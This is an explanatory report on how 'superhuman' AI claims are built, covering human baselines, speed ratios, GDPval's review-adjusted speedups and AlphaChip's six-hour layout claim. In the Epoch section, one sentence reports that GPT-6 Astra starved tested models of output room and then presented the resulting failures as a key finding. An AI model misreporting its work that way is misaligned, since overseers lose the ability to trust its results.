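# What "superhuman" means in AI claims: human baselines and comparisons of time and effort

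## What it means to say an AI system beats humans

People call an AI system "superhuman" when it outperforms humans at some task. In chess, the meaning is clear. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, with both sides playing by the same rules and against the clock. Most comparisons are less clear-cut. Someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, measures or estimates how well people do on the same tasks, and reports that the system did better. The measured or estimated human performance is called the *human baseline*.

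An AI system can beat humans by doing better work, by producing more of it, or by doing it faster or at lower cost. AI systems now do better work than experts at many tasks, so a claim of superhuman performance deserves no special suspicion. But it needs careful reading, because writers use "superhuman" for both faster work and better work, which are separate findings.

### Four claims under one word

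A claim that an AI system beats humans usually comes down to one of these:

- it does better work in the same time;
- it does the same work in less time;
- it does the same work at lower cost;
- it does more work in total, often because many copies can run at once.

None of the four implies any other. For example, a company might want a forty-page machine manual translated and count the serious errors in each version.

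| Who translates | Serious errors | Elapsed time | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, working carefully | 4 | 20 hours | 1,000 |
| Translator, working quickly | 12 | 5 hours | 250 |
| AI system, one attempt | 12 | half an hour | 10 |
| AI system, best of 200 attempts on 200 machines | 3 | half an hour | 2,000 |

Compared with the careful translator, a single attempt by the system is 40 times faster and 100 times cheaper, but it has three times as many errors. If the company instead runs the system 200 times and keeps the best version, a method called *best-of-n* (here n is 200), the system makes fewer errors than the careful translator but costs twice as much, assuming that picking the best version costs nothing.

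Whether the translator or the system produces more manuals for the same money also depends on the error limit. If the company has 2,000 dollars and allows at most four serious errors per manual, it gets two manuals from the translator and one from the system. If it allows twelve, it gets eight from the translator and 200 from the system. Either AI row of the table could be the basis for a press release about "superhuman translation."

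"Time" also has several meanings. *Wall-clock time* is the time elapsed from start to finish, however many people or machines worked in parallel. *Calendar time* runs from the day somebody asks for the work to the day they can use it, including nights, weekends and waiting. *Labour time* is the total hours worked by everyone who took part, or by every agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself). *Machine time* is the total hours run by all the computers.

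If four translators split the manual between them, wall-clock time drops to about five hours. Labour time stays at twenty hours, or rises a little because they have to agree on terms. A translator with other customers may need two weeks of calendar time for the same twenty hours of labour. The 200 attempts take half an hour of wall-clock time and a hundred hours of machine time, so the system is forty times faster than the careful translator in wall-clock time but takes five times as many hours in total. Dividing the human's calendar time by the machine's wall-clock time is misleading, even when both figures are correct. Two weeks divided by half an hour makes the system appear 672 times faster.

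A *speed ratio* is human time divided by AI time for the same task. It informs only if both results meet the same standard, which is easier to see with the standard written in:

$$S(q) = \frac{T_{\text{human}}(q)}{T_{\text{AI}}(q)}$$

Here T(q) is the *time-to-solution*, the time from the start until a result of quality q exists. In the table, at a standard of twelve errors, the ratio for a single attempt is 5 hours over half an hour, or 10. A single attempt never meets the standard of four errors, so it has no speed ratio at that standard. Best-of-200 does meet it, with a ratio of 40. The first comparison also gave 40, but that figure is not meaningful because it divided the human's time for a good translation by the system's time for a poor one.

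In practice, the standard that matters is usually an *accepted result*, one that somebody has checked and found good enough to use. A raw speed ratio leaves out the time spent checking and retrying. Human hours are also used to measure how difficult a task is, and when used that way, they don't describe the machine's speed.

### Definitions in use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. This definition concerns quality and sets a demanding human baseline. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he distinguished three kinds, which entries in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki summarize. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects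 whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on that chapter, gives the everyday example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. These match three of the four claims above fairly well. Cost is missing, which makes sense for a book about what minds could do in principle, but anyone applying the terms to a product would need to add it.

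The same notes contain a warning against treating many copies of a system as one faster system. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Working in parallel saves wall-clock time only where the task splits into parts, and the parts then have to communicate, which also takes time. A thousand agents therefore provide a thousand times the labour time per hour, but how much sooner they finish depends on the task.

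Google DeepMind researchers took another route and dropped speed altogether. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. They complained that a common way of defining AGI, by the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their own scale answers the second question with percentiles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reproduces the upper levels with their current labels:

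| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

Morris and colleagues count adults as "skilled" if they have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They rate breadth separately, which means a system can be superhuman at one narrow task and mediocre elsewhere. Their definition of performance sets no limit on time or price, so a system that outperformed every living expert would reach the top level even if it took a month and cost a fortune.

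AI 2027, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, includes a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) briefly defines this as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, "while being much faster and cheaper". Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the factor of 30 applies to finished tasks, so generating text quickly isn't enough.

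Under the AI 2027 definition, a company with 100 engineers would have the output of 90,000 copies of its best one, for a twentieth of its computing budget. The definition covers speed, cost and total output, but the system's code only has to be as good as the best engineer's, provided the system can cover every researcher's area. At the top of the DeepMind scale, "superhuman" means better than everyone, regardless of speed. In AI 2027 it means as good as the best and thirty times faster, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

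The speed requirement also makes the forecast date later. Lifland and Jurkovic treated reaching the required cost and speed as a separate step after a system can do the work, and their median guesses for this step were 6.9 and 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027: not so fast*, a critical reply, adds many months because it predicts that token costs (the price of running models) will fall about tenfold a year, while the forecast drew on a figure of about fiftyfold. By either estimate, a system as good as the company's best engineer would exist for months before it counted as superhuman.

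*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives a more recent definition that puts quality first and speed second. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it should also need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts get only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could match any superintelligence by first building one.

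### Which humans?

Genewein and colleagues ask "compared to which humans?" about the "super" in superintelligence, but set the detailed discussion aside. Anyone measuring an AI system against humans has to choose which humans first, because that choice largely determines the result.

Language-understanding tests are the standard historical example. By 2023, language models had overtaken the human scores on several popular benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and claims of superhuman reading followed. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examines where those human scores came from. One of its two main cases is SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English language-understanding tasks. The best systems beat the humans on six of them.

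Most of the humans were crowdworkers, and on nearly all the tasks they answered only a small sample of the questions given to the systems. On one yes-or-no reading task, they answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The average pay was 3.60 dollars an hour on one task where the humans trailed, and nobody recorded the pay on another, where the best system led by 7.8 points. On some tasks "human performance" meant the majority vote of five workers, while on SQuAD it meant the average of individuals. Workers on the first version of SQuAD were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, including the time to find the answer in a paragraph.

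The models in that paper are long out of date, so its scores don't show what AI can do now, but its findings about the human baselines have held up better. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding. They also concluded that without properly run comparisons, nobody could claim that humans were still better.

Even a sound baseline covers only the tasks in the test. Melanie Mitchell made this objection to a *Nature* headline in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). She argued that beating people on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name is not the same as beating them at reading comprehension. The test questions may have been in the training data, for instance, or the system may have found a shortcut. She cites a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in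 photographs of malignant tumours.

Even if the test is sound, the reference human can be an average adult, a professional, the best in the world or a team, and their abilities differ enormously. Suppose only one adult in a hundred can do a certain kind of technical drawing. A system that matches the median of those people outperforms 99.5% of all adults. It is still only "Competent" on the scale of Morris and colleagues, and half of the people who do such drawings for a living may be better.

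*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes a detailed method for comparing AI systems with the average adult. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the US means a high-school degree. The framework sets this minimum because real-world situations call for knowledge that people typically develop in adulthood and through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a similar standard, a "well-educated adult", but its definition doesn't specify a sample.

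The DeepMind procedure produces a profile showing the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. This seems clearly better than a single score, since a system can be far above the median in one faculty and below it in another. Burnell and colleagues keep response speed out of the ten faculties and recommend measuring it separately across all of them. They note that speed depends partly on thinking strategy and partly on hardware and the network. They still regard it as important, because a bug fix that arrives within a minute will usually help people far more than the same fix six hours later. Measuring speed separately is right for this report's purposes, because a reader of such a profile could see whether a system was better, faster or both.

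They also want to test the whole system, including its *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs its steps. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The human score also then depends on what testers count as "the same access to tools".

A representative sample of adults is a suitable baseline for general abilities but is of little use for specialist work. Nearly all of a few hundred randomly chosen adults would fail to lay out a computer chip or prove a theorem, so any system that could do the task at all would rank at the 99th percentile. For such tasks, the system's percentile has to be measured among professionals.

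Showing that a system beats the best human in the world is even harder, because a sample can't show that it outperforms 100% of humans, as the top DeepMind level requires. Even if 3% of the population were better than the system, a random sample of 100 people would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048), and the system could then beat everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues raise a related problem. They prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Chess avoids these problems because it has rankings and a champion. Most occupations have neither, so in practice the choice of "the company's best engineer" is a matter of opinion.

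The team comparison that Genewein and colleagues describe is a thought experiment, since hiring tens of thousands of experts for a decade as a control group is impractical. Smaller teams are feasible, but wall-clock time then differs from labour time for the humans too, so anyone making a claim about speed has to state which one they are using.

### Reporting a baseline

Many benchmark papers have no human baseline, so these choices don't arise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered a list of questions about the articles, including whether each one presented a human baseline on the task. The coding table shows 146 "yes" answers to that question and 305 "no" answers.

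Those two figures add up to 451, six more than the number of articles. Other questions in the table have totals of up to 455, so the coders apparently made more entries than there were articles. The 32.4% in the main text is 146 out of 451; out of 445 it would be 32.8%. Either way, about a third of the articles had a human baseline and two thirds had none.

The review counted any human baseline, from a careful study of professionals to a handful of crowdworkers, so the share of benchmarks with a good one must be lower. It may also have missed some baselines, because it left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. The coding involved judgement, and when second reviewers went over 46 of the articles, agreement across the categorical questions averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some benchmarks don't need human scores, such as those meant only to rank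 models against each other, but without them, a high score can't support a claim about beating people.

For authors who do have a human baseline, the most specific guidance is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each item, the standard sets out a minimum and what earns full credit. Its criteria for human baselines are as follows.

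| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | number of people and their qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | how the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| How they did | suitable summary statistics | uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important difference between the human test and the AI test |
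| Conditions | time allowed, and resources such as internet access | incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems such as poor motivation |
| If there is no baseline | why not, and some other way to interpret the score | details that support the reason, and the strengths and main uncertainties of the substitute |

Nothing in this list is specific to chemistry or biology, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be relatively straightforward to extend to other fields. The standard governs only reporting, so a report could meet the item on who took part by disclosing that its *baseliners*, the people recruited to do the tasks, were three tired students.

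The row on conditions is the most relevant to claims about speed. It separates the *time budget*, which is the limit evaluators set, from the time people used, and the two can differ greatly. In the sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate the standard, fifteen fictional experts have eight hours for the whole test and take an average of 7.5 minutes per question, with a range of 2 to 25. Calculating a speed ratio requires the time people used, but a report can meet the standard's minimum by giving only the time limit.

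## Professional tasks done "100 times faster": OpenAI's GDPval

GDPval, named after gross domestic product, is a benchmark of professional computer work that OpenAI released in September 2025. OpenAI's announcement said that AI models do these tasks about 100 times faster than experts. An appendix to the accompanying paper gives a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times for GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, when someone has to check the work. Both figures are based on the same tasks and the same times for the human experts.

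### The tasks and the graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and have the highest total wages in their sector among occupations done mostly at a computer. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the results below come from this open subset of 220.

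Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The expert who wrote the task also supplied the human deliverable, so the human baseline for each task is one piece of work by one experienced person. The experts had at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14.

Other experts from the same occupation then graded the work. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time.

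The best model in the paper was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the expert's, a *win rate* that includes ties. This comparison of quality is far more careful than the crowdworker baselines described earlier. The comparison of speed is much rougher, because nobody timed the experts.

### Adding the time to check

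OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that leading models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It adds in the next sentence that these figures cover only the model's computing time and the price of running it, and leave out the "human oversight, iteration, and integration steps" that real workplaces need. Some coverage included this caveat, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. The headline of Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper* omitted it.

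The paper's appendix puts numbers on part of what the warning covers, using four quantities:

- *H* is the time an expert needs to do the task alone, 404 minutes on average. The experts reported their own times, and reviewers from the same occupation checked them.
- *R* is the time an expert needs to review the model's deliverable, 109 minutes on average. OpenAI took this from its records of how long graders spent on a task they were seeing for the first time.
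- *M* is the time the model takes.
- *w* is the model's win rate, which stands in for the chance that the reviewer accepts a deliverable.

The simplest ratio is H/M, which Patwardhan and colleagues call "naive". For GPT-5 it is 90, so M must be about 404/90, or 4.5 minutes. This is the kind of figure behind "100x faster". It isn't an informative speed ratio in the sense defined earlier, because the two results don't have to meet the same standard. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so most of its deliverables failed to match the expert's.

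A second calculation supposes that an expert tries the model once. The expert waits for the deliverable and reviews it, which takes M + R whatever happens. With probability w the deliverable is good enough and the job is finished. Otherwise the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

$$E[T_1] = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speedup of 1.12. The expert saves about 44 minutes on a task that would otherwise take almost seven hours.

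The expert could also keep asking the model for new versions until one is acceptable. There is always a first attempt. A second happens only if the first fails, with probability 1 − w, a third with probability (1 − w)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/w, so the expected time is

$$E[T_\infty] = \frac{M + R}{w}$$

GPT-5 needs 1/0.39, or about 2.6, attempts on average, and each takes 113.5 minutes. The total is about 291 minutes, which gives a speedup of 1.39.

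The appendix gives the ratios for four OpenAI models. The model times in this table follow from the naive ratios.

| Model | Win rate | Model time (minutes) | Naive speedup | Try once, then redo by hand | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

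The models' order in the naive column is the exact reverse of their order in the other two. GPT-4o is the quickest by far, but an expert who uses it takes longer than one who works alone, and more than twice as long if the expert keeps retrying.

Costs follow the same pattern. An expert's work costs $361 per task on average at median wages, and a review costs $86. GPT-5 costs about 76 cents, which is 474 times less, so "100x cheaper" understated the difference. With review and rework included, the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.18 for one try and 1.63 for repeated tries.

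### Break-even and ceiling

Trying the model once saves time if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H. Rearranging gives

$$w > \frac{M + R}{H}$$

For GPT-5 the right-hand side is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Below that win rate, the reviews take more time than the accepted deliverables save. Retrying until a deliverable is acceptable has the same break-even point, since (M + R)/w is less than H under the same condition.

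In fact the threshold is the same for any fixed number of attempts n, after which the expert gives up and does the task by hand. The time saved is then

$$H - E[T_n] = \left(1 - (1-w)^n\right)\left(H - \frac{M+R}{w}\right)$$

The first bracket is always positive and grows with n. The second is positive above break-even and negative below it. More attempts therefore enlarge the model's effect, whether it helps or hurts, which is why retrying improves the results with GPT-5 and worsens them with GPT-4o.

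Even if every deliverable were acceptable at the first attempt (w = 100%), the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking it, which limits the speedup to H/(M + R), or about 3.6. If GPT-5 took no time at all, its speedup with retries would rise only from 1.39 to 1.45, and the maximum would rise to 3.7. To get near 100, people would have to stop checking or check in about four minutes.

GPT-5 is an old model, and a current win rate would give a better estimate. However, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a much stronger 2026 model, lists results for professional work but none for GDPval. A news report on the model's puzzle scores (EconoTimes, 2026) also says OpenAI reported none. The table below therefore starts with Claude Opus 4.1's win rate of 47.6%, ties included, and continues with hypothetical rates. It uses GPT-5's 4.5 minutes throughout, which makes little difference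 because the review takes much longer.

| Win rate | Try once, then redo by hand | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 47.6% | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| 70% | 1.72 | 2.49 |
| 80% | 2.08 | 2.85 |
| 90% | 2.63 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

Models have improved so much since GPT-5 that the lower rows are probably the relevant ones today. A model that doubled or tripled an expert's speed on this kind of work would be very important economically, though still far from making the expert 100 times faster.

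### How firm these figures are

The win rate is the least clear of the inputs. The appendix defines w as how often graders rate the model's deliverable "better than" the human's, which excludes ties, but the headline 47.6% for Claude includes them. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-5's 39.0% also includes ties. If it does, the win rate under the appendix's definition is lower and could conceivably fall below the 28% break-even point. But counting ties seems the better choice here, since an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own.

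Even with ties included, a win rate is a poor substitute for an acceptance rate, because plenty of useful work is slightly worse than what a professional with 14 years' experience would produce. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the others were "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's version. If a firm accepted everything except the bad and catastrophic work, the acceptance rate would be about 39% + 0.71 × 61%, or 82%. The speedups would then be about 2.2 and 2.9.

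The review time is probably too high for an ordinary user. Graders were new to the task and compared at least two deliverables, while a user who wrote the request already knows what they want and has only one to read. However, the user has to judge the model's work without the expert's version, which graders had for comparison.

The human time is uncertain too. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have over- or underestimated it, and people can badly misjudge their own working time, as a later section shows. The paper also gives two different averages for the same 220 tasks. The speed calculation uses 404 minutes (6.7 hours), while a table of task characteristics gives 9.49 hours, apparently based on estimates by the experts who reviewed the tasks.

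Another omission favours the human. The calculation adds 109 minutes for reviewing the model's work and nothing for reviewing the expert's, although a supervisor would often read both. It also assumes that the expert's deliverable is always acceptable. Here is what happens to GPT-5's speedups when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption changed | Try once, then redo by hand | Retry until accepted |
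|---|---|---|
| None (the paper's figures) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Experts need 9.49 hours per task | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| Experts need 30% less time than they reported | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 | 2.67 |
| Somebody also reviews the human's work | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| The firm accepts 82% of deliverables | 2.18 | 2.93 |

So GPT-5 might have saved experts no time, or made them nearly three times as fast. No plausible change to a single assumption would produce the 90-fold speedup.

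The formulas in the appendix start from a separate win rate and human time for each task, but the published ratios come from multiplying the overall averages. This overstates the savings if the model fails mostly on long tasks, and GDPval's win rates do fall as tasks get longer. Suppose half the tasks take one hour and the model wins 60% of them, while the other half take twelve hours and it wins 18%. The averages are 6.5 hours and 39%. With 1.9 hours for the model and the review, the formula gives 5.9 hours per task, less than the 6.5 hours of unaided work. But the rework falls mainly on the twelve-hour tasks and averages 5.1 hours, so the real total is 7.0 hours, more than the unaided work. A sensible user would give the model only the short tasks, and OpenAI's announcement does say that it expects savings especially where models are strong.

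The figure of 1.39 has a similar problem with retries. It assumes that every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success, regardless of the task and of what went wrong before. Patwardhan and colleagues rightly say this penalises the model, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But some tasks may simply be beyond the model. A model that always succeeds on 39% of tasks and never on the rest also has a 39% win rate, yet somebody who kept retrying it on one of the others would never finish.

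The calculation also ignores the cost of serious mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning that using them would do harm, for instance through a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables. Trying GPT-5 once saves about 54 dollars per task. If reviewers missed all the catastrophic deliverables, an average loss of around 3,000 dollars for each would cancel the savings, and a single such error in medicine or law could cost far more.

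Finally, the tasks are more clearly specified than most work. The request and files contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't have to ask a client what they want. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but say that high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole digital professions.

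### Newer models on timed tasks and real jobs

Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, has since run a test that measured how long people took. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that twelve junior accountants did simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between 30 and 180 minutes. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, scored 100% on each of its 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

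Here the model did better work than the accountants, and did it faster. It was at least three times faster than most of their attempts, and at least 18 times faster than the slowest of those. Strictly, there is no speed ratio for work of the model's standard, because no accountant matched its score of 100%. The claim that AI now outperforms junior accountants on such tasks looks sound, although it covers only four tasks. The low human scores also show how much GDPval's calculation may favour people by treating their work as always acceptable.

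Accounting tasks with a definite answer are a favourable case for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work, which is messier. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about the same context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

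Epoch staff graded the results against the standard they set for human employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

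Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

Epoch's percentage scores can't go into GDPval's formulas as w, because they measure how much of a task the model got right, and w is the chance that the whole deliverable is acceptable. If every deliverable needs at least some revision, w is zero. The formula for a single try then always predicts a loss, since it assumes that the expert throws the failed version away and starts again. In practice people repair things. If repairs take a fraction f of the time for the whole task, the expected time becomes

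$$E[T] = M + R + (1 - w)fH$$

With GDPval's average times and w at zero, the model still saves time if f is below about 72%. Whether Epoch's staff would save time therefore depends on how long the repairs take, which the scores don't measure. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% of the requirements doesn't necessarily represent 65% of the time or difficulty, since the models may have met the easier ones.

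Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A simple chart is also quick to check, so review time would limit the speedup much less than the 109-minute review does for GDPval's tasks.

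## Chip layouts in six hours: Google's AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a Google AI method for one step in designing a computer chip, deciding where the large components go. Google has used it since 2020 on its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips that run its AI models. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that it takes under six hours to generate layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The article started a dispute that has lasted for years.

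Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024 and claimed, in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, that it produces "superhuman or comparable chip layouts in hours, rather than taking weeks or months". A "comparable" layout only has to match the human one, so speed is the only advantage Google claims for every layout. Headlines such as VentureBeat's *Google claims its AI can design computer chips in under 6 hours* made a broader claim, although the method handles only one step in designing one part of a chip.

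The human times here are even vaguer than GDPval's estimates, and the human layouts are secret.

### How the method places components

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller. A block contains up to a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros, which can't overlap and must leave room for the cells and wiring. Long wires slow signals and use more power, and if too many wires have to cross the same spot, some won't fit.

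AlphaChip builds a layout in four steps:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first, each on the centre of a grid square.
3. A simpler program places the clusters, treating connections as springs that pull connected parts together.
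4. Another program calculates a cost for the finished layout, and training adjusts the network to make low-cost placements more likely.

Then the network starts again with an empty grid. This is *reinforcement learning*, or learning from trial and reward, and the reward is the cost with a minus sign in front. The cost has three parts:

$$\text{cost} = W + \lambda C + \gamma D$$

*W* is the estimated length of the wiring, *C* is congestion (how crowded the wiring is in the busiest squares), *D* is density (how full the fullest squares are), and λ and γ are weights. To estimate the wiring for a group of connected points, the program adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) fit into a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so their estimated wiring length is 8.

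This score is a *proxy cost* because it stands in for the real test, in which commercial design software places the cells, routes the wires and calculates power and timing. The real test can take up to 72 hours, and the network needs tens of thousands of trial layouts to learn from, so it is trained on a score that a program can calculate quickly.

For the *Nature* results, Google first trained the network on 20 other TPU blocks (*pre-training*) and then continued training it on each new block (*fine-tuning*).

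### What the six hours leave out

The six hours are the upper limit for fine-tuning on one block. Other steps come before and after.

| Step | Time | Part of the six hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 20 other blocks | 48 hours on 20 workers | no |
| Rough initial placement by commercial software | not published | no |
| Fine-tuning on the new block | up to 6 hours on 16 workers | yes |
| Placing the cells and evaluating the result with commercial software | 4 to 8 hours | no |
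| Detailed routing and final optimisation | not published | no |

A "worker" here is one graphics processor (GPU) and ten ordinary processors (CPUs). The 4 to 8 hours are an estimate from slides for ISPD, a chip-design conference. The months counted for human designers also exclude the work in the last row, because Google hands that work to another company in both cases.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), chip-design researcher Igor Markov objected to the first row, calling it misleading to exclude pre-training time. He is right as a matter of accounting, but nobody counts the years human designers spent learning their trade, and Google can reuse a pre-trained network on many blocks. Even if all 48 hours of pre-training were counted toward one block, plus six for fine-tuning and eight for the evaluation, the total would be 62 hours, still far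 less than several weeks.

The second row caused a separate argument because the *Nature* article didn't mention it. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng et al., 2023), a study from the University of California, San Diego, found that Google's released code expects a circuit that other software has already placed once, and uses those positions when it forms the clusters. The San Diego group first found that this information shortened the wiring by up to 10% on one design. When they repeated the experiment on another design with newer code, the results were about as good without it, as Google had maintained.

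The time humans took is less clear. Mirhoseini and colleagues refer to months, but their caption to a picture of one TPU block gives "several weeks". Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* also gives several weeks, and a trade report, Tech Design Forum's *AI's design speedups, with and without machine learning* (2021), gives six to eight. Nobody has published a record of hours. If the humans took six weeks, or 1,008 hours of calendar time, AlphaChip was 168 times faster at six hours. One engineer working 40-hour weeks would have spent 240 hours over that period, which lowers the ratio to 40. An engineer working on several blocks at once would have spent fewer hours on each.

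Human designers spent part of their time waiting for software. A designer places the macros, waits for the commercial software to evaluate the layout, and then tries again or asks colleagues to change the circuit. Twenty evaluations at the full 72 hours each would take 60 days. The human time includes many of these full evaluations, while the six hours include none. Markov also asked whether the human time includes circuit changes and idle periods, and Google hasn't broken that time down.

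People can place macros much faster when less depends on the result. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a later San Diego study by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues that a journal accepted in December 2025, human experts from IBM and two universities needed under 12 hours per design. They didn't have to satisfy a product team, so this doesn't contradict Google's figure of months. It does suggest that Google's figure covers the whole process of getting a block accepted for production, of which placing macros is only a part.

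### The designers Google compared it with

The human baseline in the *Nature* paper is the production design of the previous TPU. Google's chip designers made it with commercial tools and supplied the figures for their best layouts. In one respect this is an unusually good baseline, because the designers were professionals doing their real job on a valuable product and had good reason to do it well.

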